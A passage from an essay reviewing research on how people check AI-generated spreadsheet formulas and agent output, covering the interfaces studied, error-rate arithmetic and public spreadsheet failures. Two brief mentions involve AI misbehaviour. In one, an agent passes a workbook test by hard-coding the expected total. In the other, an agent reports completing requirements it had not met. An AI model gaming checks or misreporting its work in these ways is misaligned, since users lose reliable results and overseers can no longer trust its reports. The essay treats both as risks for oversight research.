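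This survey relies entirely on self-reports, and the trust it measures is an attitude, so the results do not show who checks. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites, has the same problem. It examined the effects of confidence and reported reductions in mental effort, but the workers described that effort themselves. Someone who reports thinking less may have stopped checking, or may only have saved the effort of writing a first draft.

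There is some evidence that self-ratings are a poor guide to behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), an evaluation of an AI literacy workshop, students' self-ratings did not predict how they managed their use of a language model in a science task, or how well they did. The workshop also had clearer effects on what students did than on how they rated themselves.

In *TableTalk*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had 20 people work with an agent that builds a spreadsheet through conversation and offers three possible next steps at each turn. The experiment was not designed to measure checking. Other spreadsheet users were 2.3 times more likely to prefer the spreadsheets made with TableTalk to those made with a simpler agent. TableTalk also reduced the participants' mental load, and they spent 112 seconds less thinking about spreadsheet operations, or 12.6% of the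 task time.

Despite these advantages, a spreadsheet that users prefer can still contain a silent error. Some of the thinking that TableTalk saves them might have exposed a wrong formula. Liang and colleagues recommend that users always be able to stop or undo an agent's actions, but also be able to turn off the controls for accepting them. A user who turns off these controls no longer has to decide whether to accept each step, and will probably look closely only when something seems wrong.

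### Rejecting correct formulas

Users can also trust an assistant too little and reject correct output, which is called under-reliance. For example, someone might delete the correct FILTER formula for the sales manager's average because it looks unfamiliar.

Including this risk makes the inequality a little longer:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*

The new term contains *f*, the chance that a check leads the user to reject a correct formula, and *R*, the cost of each such rejection. If *R* is £20 of wasted work and the skilled user wrongly rejects 2% of correct formulas, the term adds 39p to the cost of each check, and checking is still worthwhile at a 2% chance of error. If the novice wrongly rejects 15%, it adds £2.94. His checks save £3 on average, so they would barely be worth making even if they took no time. Out of 1,000 formulas, he would find six of the 20 wrong ones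 and reject 147 correct ones.

Users who reject a formula also have to replace it. If they write the replacement themselves, they may introduce an error where there was none. According to Panko, people in laboratory experiments left errors in at least 1% of the formula cells they built. A user who asks the assistant for another version avoids that risk but has a new formula to check.

None of the studies described here measured how often people reject correct spreadsheet formulas, but there are signs of the problem in other tasks. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 on the 20 logic problems, slightly more than the people who used it in either of Fernandes and colleagues' studies. Some people may have overruled correct answers, although others may have written prompts that led to worse ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers made people think before accepting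 an AI's suggestion, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones.

General advice to be more sceptical can do harm as well as good, because a user who can't tell right formulas from wrong ones will reject some of both.

### Does skill protect against over-reliance?

One argument that skilled users check more is that they have more reason to, since checking takes them less time and finds more errors. The maze studies support part of this, because people relied less on wrong answers when checking was easier. In the Dartmouth survey, more experienced users were also far more likely to say that they always tested their spreadsheet models. The Edinburgh students who claimed to understand language models trusted ChatGPT less. But the Dartmouth and Edinburgh findings are self-reports, and the maze studies did not compare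 people with different levels of skill.

The opposing argument is that skill and good experience make people complacent. Brown and Gould's experienced developers were confident in spreadsheets that mostly contained errors. Bishop and McDaid's professionals, who read formulas easily, were worse than students at noticing a missing zero. Frequent users of ChatGPT trusted it more. The first two studies measured errors that people made or missed, but the formulas were written by humans. The ChatGPT finding relies on users' reports of their own attitudes.

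The arguments concern different parts of the inequality, so both can be right. Skill raises the detection rate and lowers the cost of a check, while good experience lowers the believed chance of error. Dividing the original inequality by *d* × *L* gives the lowest believed chance at which a check still pays:

| Loss from an error | Skilled user checks above | Novice checks above |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |
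| £500 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| £50 | 6.3% | 67% |

In this example, a skilled user would have to think an error more than ten times less likely than a novice does before she became less likely to check. This large margin suggests that skill usually gives some protection, especially when a lot is at stake. If an error would cost only £50, even a skilled user who believes that 2% of formulas are wrong has no reason to check, but the formula may feed into a larger result whose importance she doesn't see at the time.

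The margin also depends on skilled users keeping a realistic idea of how often the assistant is wrong. They can do this only by continuing to check, and checks find fewer errors as the assistant improves. If 2% of formulas are wrong and a skilled user catches 80% of the errors in the formulas she checks, she will find one error every 62 checks on average. If she checks only one formula in ten, she will usually accept hundreds of formulas before she finds a mistake.

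## Interfaces meant to make checking easier

Skilled users may stop checking because each check takes time, while novices may stop because their checks would probably miss the errors. Interfaces that make checks quicker or more likely to catch errors could help both groups. Several research teams have built such interfaces, but they tested them mostly on people who already knew spreadsheets or AI agents well.

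In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) coined the term "co-audit" for tools that help people double-check what an AI has produced, much as advice on prompts helps them write the request. They used spreadsheet calculations as their example because errors in them often have serious consequences. They argued that warnings to check AI output were no longer enough because the output was becoming harder to check.

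### Splitting a calculation into columns

Several of the same researchers also worked on one of the first co-audit tools. Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, in *ColDeco*, describe an Excel add-in for checking a column that an AI has calculated. In their example, a user asks for everyone's initials. The first few rows look right, and the add-in offers three ways to look further:

- A description says which characters the calculation takes from which columns. The add-in builds it from the code with templates, so it can't simply repeat the user's request.
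- Summary rows show one example of each way the calculation behaves. Here there are two groups, nine people with initials and two with an empty result. The two have no middle name.
- Helper columns show intermediate results. One contains the first two initials and another the last, and the user can keep splitting until the failing part is visible.

The add-in labels each value by simple features, such as whether it is empty, positive or an error, and groups rows with the same labels. This works well for blanks but less well for wrong numbers. Suppose a column should flag expenses above 70,000, but the formula uses 7,000, like the seeded error that most of Bishop and McDaid's professionals failed to correct. Expenses of 20,000 and 80,000 are both positive and both give "Exceeds Limit", so the add-in groups them together. If it picks the row with 80,000 as its example, the result will look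 correct.

Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 people to judge four AI-generated columns each, with seven minutes per column. Everyone had descriptions and summary rows for all four columns, and helper columns for two. Participants gave the right verdict in 43 of 48 cases when the column was correct, but in only 20 of 48 when it had a bug. They gave the wrong verdict in 12 of the other 28 buggy cases and ran out of time in 16. The 43 right verdicts are weak evidence that people could check well, because the correct columns came from the simpler tasks and someone who accepted everything would have judged all of them correctly.

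Helper columns brought no significant improvement. In one task with a bug, two of the 12 people who had them gave the right verdict, compared with seven of the 12 who didn't, though the difference could be chance. To reach the faulty part, users had to split the calculation four times, which filled the sheet with columns they didn't need. People with helper columns were also less confident in their answers, so the columns did not give them false assurance.

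Ferdowsi and colleagues think the time limit hid the benefit of helper columns, which participants rated highly. One called the feature a "show-your-work button". But both versions included the other two aids, so the experiment can't show whether people do better with ColDeco than with ordinary Excel.

The study also doesn't settle whether the tool helps less skilled users. Sixteen of the 24 participants used only a few basic functions such as SUM and AVERAGE, and eight used a wider variety, but the results are not broken down by experience. Most participants were also at least moderately experienced programmers, so even those who knew few spreadsheet functions may have found it natural to break a calculation into parts.

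Judging by the comments, the tool takes some learning. Several people struggled to understand the summary rows, and one used them only in the last task. Ratings for this feature rose during the session, so practice probably helps, but someone who opens the tool once a month may never get enough practice. ColDeco also worked only on calculated columns, so the sales manager could not have used it on her average, which is a single cell.

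### Stopping an agent at each step

Pista, the Excel agent that Sabouri and colleagues built, stops as it works so that the user can check each step.

The team began with a simpler prototype, which eight people used to plan orders for a food warehouse. The prototype described each step, highlighted the cells it had changed and let users correct the step. Although six of the users worked with spreadsheets every day, all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to raise problems they had not considered. Four complained that they could see which values had changed but not how the agent had calculated them, because clicking on each cell to see its formula was impractical across a large range. Five hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict what else would change.

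Users who can read a formula may still not know what to question. Someone who understands SUMIFS, for example, may not think to ask whether the order list includes cancelled orders.

Pista is designed to address each of these complaints. Before it starts, it shows a plan and a list of decisions that the user may want to change, such as how to treat missing values. It then stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each stop, a side panel explains what Pista did and why, and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If one VLOOKUP formula fills 500 cells, the user can read that formula instead of looking through 500 highlighted results.

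The user can also ask about a step or correct it, and Pista suggests questions and corrections. When a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old version, so the user can compare the two or go back.

Sixteen people then did two tasks, each with five requirements. They used Pista for one task and a version without these features for the other. That version only changed the workbook and summarised the changes.

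| Average | Pista | Version without the features | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% | Described as comparable |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 | None reported |
| Relevant statements when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 | Significant (*p* = 0.015) |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 | Significant (*p* < 0.001) |

The total number of issues identified was 34 across the 16 sessions with Pista and 28 across the 16 without it. These totals include problems that the tool pointed out as well as those the user noticed. They also don't measure the share of errors found, because the agent could make different mistakes in each session. For example, a user who finds two out of two errors has a lower count than one who finds three out of six, despite finding a larger share.

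The finding that Pista users gave richer explanations is better supported. The researchers counted statements that named a step, a reason, a formula, an error or a specific cell. However, Pista had just shown its users most of these things, while people who used the other version talked mainly about errors. Understanding more of what the agent had done also did not lead to clearly better workbooks, as almost half the requirements were still unmet.

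Participants gave examples of mistakes they believed they would otherwise have missed. Five said that the list of decisions had drawn their attention to such mistakes. According to the logs, only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas and cell ranges, although others may have read it without clicking on anything. Ten used the explanations in words, and 15 used branching.

All 16 participants had used Excel before, and most had one to five years of spreadsheet experience. They were young and highly educated, and most used language models often. The researchers acknowledge that this group may not represent less technical users, and they report no comparison by skill. One participant valued being able to check midway even without fully understanding a step. Another felt they were learning what the formulas did, which could matter more to a novice than to an expert. But a novice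 who sees a formula on the panel still has to read it or trust the explanation beside it.

### Agreeing on a plan before the work starts

Copilot's plan mode involves users before there is anything in the workbook to check. In the prototype that Kumar and colleagues tested, the agent first asks clarifying questions, an approach partly inspired by TableTalk. It then writes a plan that users can edit, and they can run the first few steps before deciding whether to continue. The agent cannot change the workbook while planning.

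The 24 participants each did one task with the plan mode and one with an agent that started work immediately. Half the participants built a budget and a schedule, and the rest used data to choose a holiday and a film. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. With the plan mode, they stated 14% of their requirements only after seeing changes in the workbook, compared with 41% without it.

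Such questions help when a request is ambiguous, like the business owner's about the average hourly rate, and users can answer them without knowing formulas.

People paid less attention to the plan itself. Only ten of the 24 changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly. Six ran part of it before continuing. Yet 14 spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and consider it valuable in its own right. They cite a similar result from Kazemitabaar and colleagues, who found that steering controls in data analysis notebooks made people feel more in control without improving their performance.

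Feeling in control can make a tool more pleasant to use, but it doesn't fix errors in formulas. The researchers suggest that people who answer every question and accept the plan may end up with a workbook based on what the agent prioritized. They also cite a study by He and colleagues that, according to Sabouri and colleagues, showed that plausible but flawed plans easily mislead people.

The finished workbooks had similar features, such as charts and expense categories, with and without planning, but the researchers did not check whether the formulas were correct. Nearly everyone was very satisfied with the result (22 people with planning and 23 without).

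The study also excluded people unfamiliar with formulas, because the researchers wanted participants who could interpret the agent's edits. That was sensible for comparing the two modes, but it left out the people who might most need a plan in plain language.

Nine participants stated more requirements than average at the start of both tasks, and they got more enjoyment from working without planning. Kumar and colleagues infer that planning is more useful to people who are worse at putting everything into one prompt. This seems plausible, but it rests on the preferences of a small group, and a longer request isn't necessarily a better one.

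### Errors that remain in plain view

Even when an agent keeps a full record of its work, users may not find its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with a web-browsing agent in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Their studies did not involve spreadsheets, but they measured how often people recognise a wrong result, which the Pista and plan mode studies did not.

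In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent tasks and could read a record of every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Others missed that the agent had assumed the family came from out of state, which affected the price.

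The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. The participants judged finished answers, some of which were wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

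People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website but not that it misread the page.

The figures in the table are only suggestive, because each summary came with its own three tasks and the checklist may have had the easier ones.

The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the original record and half with a new interface. The new one linked a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. The published averages make it possible to work out how many answers people judged correctly:

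| | Original record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider meaningful. The gain came entirely from two fewer rejections of right answers. People recognised no more of the wrong answers, though they recognised them faster, and they were more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain and could be close to zero.

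The researchers suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. They prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported completing it, even if it had not. They also saw people check easily verified parts, such as arithmetic, but miss an error elsewhere.

The same could happen with a spreadsheet. Someone might confirm that three payroll amounts add up to the right total but never check where the hourly rates came from. All the participants were somewhat familiar with AI agents, so experience did not prevent these mistakes, though the studies did not compare them with beginners.

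### When the grid itself is hard to reach

A person may know how to check a formula and still find it slow because of how they have to read the sheet. Monash University's *Advancing Accessibility and Productivity for Blind Users with AI* explains that screen readers, which turn the contents of a screen into speech or braille, present content one element at a time. A sighted user can glance down a column and notice a blank cell or a figure with too many digits, but a blind user has to move through the cells and remember what was in them.

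*I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* (Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2026) examines how 12 blind screen-reader users verify AI output in spreadsheet tasks where accuracy matters. It describes how hard it is to form an overall picture of a two-dimensional grid when moving through it cell by cell. In terms of the earlier inequality, this raises the effort of a check without implying that the person is any less able to recognise an error once they reach it. An experienced blind accountant could therefore detect errors at an expert's rate and still have as much reason as a novice not to check.

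Screen readers do not convey some of the visual information that users need to check an edit. *If We Had the Information That We Need to Interpret the World* (2026) reports that 16 blind or low-vision participants asked sighted colleagues for help when they could not verify their own edits. Some of the problems they described concerned appearance, such as text cut off at the edge of a box, which the screen reader did not report. Screen reader users could also miss an agent's changes to a spreadsheet if the agent marks changed cells only with colour.

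The designs described above would probably differ in how well they suit screen reader users. A panel that gives one formula and its ranges as text saves them from going through the cells it fills one by one. Helper columns add more cells to go through, and a diagram of branches is useful only if its structure is also available in words. These are inferences from how screen readers work, because the experiments with ColDeco, Pista and plan mode report no results for these users.

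A blind user could also ask the assistant to describe the sheet. This may save much effort, but the user then relies on the same system to do the work and to check it. Low rates of checking in this group are not evidence of weak spreadsheet skills, and a course on formulas would not solve the problem.

### Do these tools replace skill?

Users still need skill with most of these interfaces, but a different skill. The sales manager's faulty average shows what each one would still leave her to do.

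| Aid | What it could show her | What she would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results | A total of 5,000 and a count of 40 | To know that 40 is too many |
| The formula and its ranges | SUMIFS divided by COUNTIFS | To read both functions and notice the missing condition |
| A plan | "Calculate the average first-quarter order" | Some other way to check the formula |
| A list of assumptions | "The count includes orders from every quarter" | To know that it shouldn't |

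Showing the formula helps people who can already read it. Checking intermediate results and assumptions relies more on domain knowledge, which the manager has. A good list of assumptions could therefore make up for much of the spreadsheet skill she lacks, because she would be checking assumptions about orders rather than a COUNTIFS formula.

Getting the right assumption onto the list is difficult. An agent can report that it chose one kind of average over another, because it can identify that choice when making it or afterwards. But if it left out a condition by mistake, it may describe the formula as if it included that condition. Pista's suggested questions have the same limitation, because a language model generates them from general instructions.

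Some evidence suggests that this kind of help can benefit non-experts. Sabouri and colleagues cite SQLucid, a system by Tian and colleagues that improved non-experts' accuracy and lets people edit plain-language explanations of database queries. This is encouraging for spreadsheets because users could correct a calculation without writing the query themselves. None of the spreadsheet experiments described here tested whether novices gain more than experts from such tools, or whether a novice with one can match an expert without one.

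### More trust without more detection

Participants repeatedly said they trusted Pista more because they could inspect its work. One said this extra trust meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when verifying. The participant saw this as an advantage, and it might be one, because someone who has checked every step has less reason to check the finished workbook again.

Sabouri and colleagues argue that trust built up this way is better founded than trust in a finished result, because people have seen the evidence. But trust is well founded only if it is higher for correct work than for incorrect work, and they did not measure trust in the two separately. Their participants trusted Pista more than the version without its features, although both met about the same share of requirements. In the web-browsing study, which did separate right answers from wrong ones, confidence rose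 most when people accepted a wrong answer.

An interface can therefore improve checking and still let more errors through, because the number of errors a user catches depends on how many results they check as well as how well they check them. Suppose an assistant writes 100 wrong formulas over a year. A user who checks 80 of them and recognises half of those as wrong catches 40. A new interface raises her detection rate to 60%, but she feels safer and checks only 60 of the wrong formulas, so she catches 36. She would need a detection rate of 67% to catch 40 again.

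These numbers are invented. The experiments don't show how much people reduce their checking in everyday use, because each lasted about an hour and the researchers were watching. In a longer trial, researchers could put the same errors into the work of novices and experts and record which results they opened, which errors they found and which correct results they rejected. The trial could also show whether an interface still helps once people are used to it.

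Users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design. According to Sabouri and colleagues, people in a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues preferred less demanding interfaces but did worse with them than with ones that forced them to think. A company that keeps the version its customers rate more highly could end up with the one in which they catch fewer errors.

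## From one user's checks to a dependable workbook

Whichever interface people use, some errors will stay in the finished workbook. The average number of these residual errors is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

Here *N* is the number of formulas the assistant writes and *e* is the share it gets wrong. The user checks a share *c* of the formulas and corrects a share *d*, the correction rate, of the errors in them. The assistant makes *N* × *e* errors, and checking removes a share *c* × *d* of them.

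### Residual errors in 100 formulas

Suppose an agent writes 100 formulas and gets five wrong. Suppose also that users correct formula errors at the rates Bishop and McDaid found, which were 79% for professionals and 63% for students.

| Who checks | Share of formulas checked | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | All | 1.05 | 65% |
| Student | All | 1.85 | 85% |
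| Professional | Half | 3.03 | 95% |
| Nobody | None | 5.00 | Over 99% |

A professional who checks all 100 formulas leaves 0.8 fewer errors than a student who does the same. She loses that advantage if she checks fewer than about 80 of them. She catches 79% of the errors in the formulas she checks, so checking 80% of the formulas would catch about 63% of all the errors, the same share that the student catches by checking every formula.

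The last column is calculated from the chance that a given formula is still wrong. For the professional who checks everything, this is 5% × 0.21, or 1.05%. The chance that all 100 formulas are right is 0.9895¹⁰⁰, or 35%, so even in the best of these cases the workbook probably contains an error.

A better model can make up for a complete lack of checking. If the assistant gets 0.5% of formulas wrong and nobody checks them, 0.5 errors remain on average. That is about half as many as the professional left after checking every formula when the assistant got 5% wrong. An unchecked assistant that gets about 1% wrong would leave the same number of errors as the professional did. Checking would still help at 0.5%, since the professional could cut the average to about 0.1.

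However, people may use a better agent to build bigger workbooks. An unchecked workbook with 1,000 formulas and a 0.5% error rate has five errors, as many as one with 100 formulas and a 5% error rate.

### Copied formulas and bad repairs

The chances in the table assume that errors are independent, but errors in copied formulas aren't. If an agent writes ten formulas and uses each one to fill a column of ten cells, the workbook has 100 formula cells. At a 5% error rate, five of them are wrong on average before anyone checks, the same as with independent errors. But the ten cells in each column are either all right or all wrong, so the chance that the unchecked workbook contains any error falls from over 99% to 40%. If it does contain one, at least ten cells are wrong.

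Real workbooks can be far more repetitive than this. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, lists one with 67,013 formula cells but only 351 unique formulas. If each unique formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 97%. On average, three or four formulas would be wrong, and since each fills an average of about 190 cells, several hundred cells could be wrong. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that in 50 working spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues audited, each error covered about ten cells on average.

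It therefore makes more sense to let *N* stand for unique formulas. There are far fewer of these to check, as long as each one has copied properly.

The calculation also assumes that checkers never damage a correct formula. If they spoil a share *b* of the correct formulas they check, they add more errors than they fix when (1 − *e*) × *b* is larger than *e* × *d*. For the student, the limit is about 3.3% when the assistant gets 5% of formulas wrong. When the assistant gets only 0.5% wrong, the limit drops to 0.3%, so a student who spoils more than about one correct formula in 300 would do better not to check the workbook.

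In everyday use, people may correct fewer errors than these correction rates suggest. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the average detection rate at 60% across nine experiments with over 1,000 people, so the students' 63% is typical. But he also describes a study by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors, and fewer than 40% of them found any given error in the harder half. At a correction rate of 40%, a person who checked all 100 formulas would leave three errors, about as many as the professional who checks only half.

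Finally, the calculation covers only formulas, so it leaves out wrong inputs and ambiguous requests.

### Error rates in human-built spreadsheets

Researchers know much more about *e* for people than for AI. According to Panko, people make errors in 1 to 5% of simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a line of a program, and they make errors in spreadsheet cells at a similar rate.

| Source of the figure | Cells with an error |
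|---|---|
| 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone | 3.9% on average |
| Three working spreadsheets, inspected intensively | 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5% |
| Audit by Powell and colleagues, about 3¼ hours per spreadsheet | 0.9% |
| Audit with checking software only | 0.4% |

Laboratory researchers know the right answer and can find every error, while auditors of working spreadsheets can count only the errors they notice. The quicker audits in the table found fewer errors. The lower figures for working spreadsheets therefore don't show that they are better than laboratory ones. The figures also vary between reviews. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, for example, quotes an average of 5.2% for 43 working spreadsheets.

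Pryor also points out that it is often unclear whether published error rates are shares of all cells, of formula cells or of unique formulas. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) explains that Panko and his colleague Halverson count an error once, in the cell where it first occurs, even if copying repeats it elsewhere. Rates counted this way match *e* most closely.

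The illustrative 5% is therefore at the top of the usual human range, and 0.5% would be lower than almost any rate measured in people. At 3.9%, a person who builds 100 formulas by hand makes about four errors. An assistant with the same error rate would produce a workbook that starts out no worse. The main difference is that a person who builds the workbook by hand has read every formula at least once.

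Skill seems to have surprisingly little effect on how many errors people make when building spreadsheets. Panko and Sprague found no significant differences in error rates among undergraduates, business students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and business students with at least 250 hours of it, according to *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008). Panko reports that in other kinds of work, beginners make at most about twice as many errors as experienced people. If an assistant writes the formulas, everyone starts with the assistant's error rate, apart from any difference their requests make, so skill affects the workbook mainly through checking.

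### Why experts don't share what they know

A firm could raise the correction rate for everyone if its best spreadsheet users taught the others. *How do you even know that stuff?* (Xia, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) examines why this often doesn't happen, using 31 interviews with people who use spreadsheets at work, including analysts, scientists, administrators and a lawyer.

Some experts expected other people to break their spreadsheets. One data scientist locked a whole file because several colleagues would use it, and a mistake could take a long time to trace. Others did not want to spend time explaining. A teaching administrator avoided sharing her spreadsheets because colleagues would ask why she had done things a certain way. A head of treasury left out the safeguards she normally used for herself when she shared a workbook, because they confused people.

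Many interviewees also thought spreadsheet skill was too ordinary to be worth teaching. One manager said of Excel that "everybody knows how to use it", but also called his own knowledge embarrassing after more than 20 years and passed difficult tasks to "the spreadsheet person". He valued colleagues who knew Excel, yet his firm never looked for it when interviewing applicants. An auditor who asked her IT department about Excel got no answer and joked that the question was beneath them.

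People did learn when colleagues shared what they knew. Several copied methods from colleagues' files, and one civil servant started learning Excel after a colleague said how much easier it would make a task.

These are people's own accounts, which the researchers had collected for other purposes, 14 in 2018 and 17 in early 2023. They can't show how common each reason is or how many errors result. They also predate spreadsheet agents. The manager could now send a difficult formula to an assistant instead of the spreadsheet expert. That would save the expert's time, but the expert would never see the formula, and someone who couldn't have written it would have to check it.

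### Tests that stay in the workbook

In *Spreadsheet Guardian*, Kulesz, Käfer and Wagner (2016) tried to spread one person's knowledge without relying on teaching. A few users write tests for a workbook, and the software runs those tests in the background for everyone who edits it later.

To write a test, a user marks the input and result cells, then enters some inputs and the results they should produce. For the payroll of Ana, Ben and Cara, a test could contain their hours and rates and an expected total of 660. If someone later changed the total to =SUM(D2:D3), the software would report a result of 500 instead of 660. The user can work out the 660 on a calculator, so writing the test takes more domain knowledge than skill with formulas.

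The researchers ran three experiments with 29 end users and 42 computer science students. In the first, end users learned from two short tutorials how to write tests. They marked every result cell correctly and chose reasonable values, though a few missed an input cell or marked one too many. Test writers therefore don't have to be experts, although the researchers had excluded people who only typed in data and never changed formulas.

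In the other two experiments, people had to extend a workbook that compared mobile phone tariffs. Everyone had software that looked for suspicious patterns, but only some also had the tests from the first experiment. The workbook's lookups took their column numbers from cells with white text on a white background, so adding a column made them return the wrong prices. One monthly charge, for example, appeared as €0.14 instead of €4.99.

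The tests did not make the finished workbooks significantly more correct. Most people broke the workbook with or without tests, and nobody in the student group that had them produced a correct one. The task was too hard for many participants. Some students struggled with IF, and several experienced end users struggled with VLOOKUP. The tests could reveal that something was wrong, but people still had to find the cause and fix it.

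The tests may have made people more realistic, though. Among those who expressed a definite opinion about their own workbook, 18 of the 28 without tests were confident in one that was wrong, compared with nine of the 23 with tests. Kulesz and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the groups are small enough that chance could explain the difference. Still, a user who knows a workbook is wrong can at least ask for help before using it.

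Tests like these might be more useful now, because a beginner who sees a warning can ask an agent to repair the formula. But the agent could pass the test by typing 660 into the total instead of fixing the formula. A second test with different hours would catch this.

### What 121 public failures can show

Errors that get past every check sometimes end up in the news. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026, mostly from an archive kept by the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group.

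Wrong formulas or faulty logic caused 35 of the incidents, or 29%. Another 19 came from data entry and 17 from moving or rearranging data. In 2026, for example, one shifted row in an Excel file led California to send Sutter County about $105 million for education instead of $25 million. The county noticed the error, which could be spotted without reading a formula, and returned the extra money.

In 32 of the incidents, more than a quarter, the harm did not depend on a wrong calculation. In 2023, for example, the Police Service of Northern Ireland published a spreadsheet in which one sheet named all 10,799 of its officers and staff. An agent that wrote perfect formulas would not prevent such a disclosure, and it might add sheets that the user doesn't think to remove before sharing the file.

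The case most relevant to AI is the 2026 Hobart Cup, a 2,400-metre horse race that was about 37 metres too short because of a spreadsheet that gave the positions of the starting barriers. Experienced staff had known that the position needed correcting, but they had never recorded this in the file. After they left, their successors used the spreadsheet without correcting it.

Thorne and Collins argue that AI could make this kind of failure more common by changing what it means to be the author of a spreadsheet. The staff in Hobart lost knowledge they once had, whereas a generated workbook may be one that nobody ever understood. Thorne and Collins also expect AI to make fewer small slips but to repeat its mistakes consistently.

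The second prediction fits what happens when an agent copies a formula down a column. The first is plausible, but it compares AI with a standard that human authors rarely meet. Kulesz and colleagues report that 88.1% of respondents to the Dartmouth survey said they spent no time documenting their spreadsheets. Pryor describes a developer who had never been told how to treat a tax allowance and had been given a competitor's undocumented spreadsheet to copy. An agent's user at least has to write a request, and a firm that kept the request with the workbook would have a partial record of its purpose. That record would still lack anything the user didn't know or didn't think to mention, such as the true starting point of a race.

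Thorne and Collins do not trace any of the 121 incidents to AI, but this is only weak evidence that generated formulas are safe. News reports seldom explain a spreadsheet error in detail, let alone identify who or what wrote the formula. Errors can also take years to be discovered. A mistake in a spreadsheet for the ventilation of a children's hospital in Edinburgh went unnoticed for eight years and led to £16 million of remedial work. Agents that build whole workbooks have been in wide use for much less time than that.

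A public record is also a biased sample, as Thorne and Collins acknowledge. It contains mostly severe cases and leaves out errors that people corrected quietly or never found. The number of incidents is not a good measure of change over time, because the researchers searched specifically for cases from mid-2024 onwards. A list of failures also cannot show how many organisations used the same kinds of spreadsheet without harm.

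### Checks that need little skill with formulas

Reconciliation, which means comparing a result with a figure from an independent source, could have revealed many of these incidents. The trading company Crypto.com mistakenly refunded A$10.5 million and did not notice for seven months because nobody had compared the payment with the refund it owed. Thorne and Collins recommend simple checks before anyone uses a result, such as whether all the expected records are there and whether the subtotals match the final total.

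Someone who can't read formulas can do this, but it works better for some errors than others. Suppose the bank's records show that the three employees should receive 660 in total.

| Error in the payroll | Comparison | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The total leaves out Cara's pay | Total against the bank's 660 | Yes, because the workbook shows 500 |
| The average rate is 21.67, but the owner needs the cost per hour | Average × 30 hours against 660 | Yes, because the result is 650 |
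| Ana's rate is typed into her formula | Total against the bank's 660 | Not until her rate changes |
| A sort moved the names but not the amounts | Total against the bank's 660 | No, because the total is still right |

The fourth error would show up if the clerk compared each person's pay with the previous month's. In every case, the figure used for comparison has to come from outside the assistant's work, or both figures might contain the same mistake.

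Reconciliation can be added to the earlier calculation as a second layer. If it catches a share *r* of the errors left after checking, the average falls to

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*) × (1 − *r*)

The student left 1.85 errors and the professional 1.05, so the student would match her if reconciliation caught 43% of the errors he had missed. None of the studies described here measured this share, *r*, and it would vary widely between workbooks. But 43% is low enough to suggest that a careful clerk with a good independent total could do as well as an expert without one.

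Reviewing the most important results first also helps, because errors differ enormously in how much harm they do. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* puts the share of spreadsheets with a "show stopper" error at only about 5%. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), Powell and colleagues reported 117 confirmed errors from an audit of 25 working spreadsheets. According to *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), 47 of these had no effect on the results, while the largest had an impact of $100 million.

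Suppose a decision depends on ten of the agent's 100 formulas, and the professional has time to check only ten. If she picks them at random, an average of 0.46 errors remain among the ten that affect the decision, compared with 0.1 if she checks the ten that affect it. Either way, about 4.6 errors remain in the workbook. Finding the right ten takes some skill because she has to trace the result back through every formula it depends on, but the person making the decision can tell her which result to start from.

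Thorne and Collins apply the same principle to whole workbooks. They advise organisations to base the amount of review on a spreadsheet's consequences, whatever its size. Some of the worst failures they collected came from fairly ordinary workbooks that set a tax rate or counted votes. Size may be an even poorer guide to how much review a workbook needs when AI is involved, since an agent can produce a large workbook for a trivial purpose in minutes.

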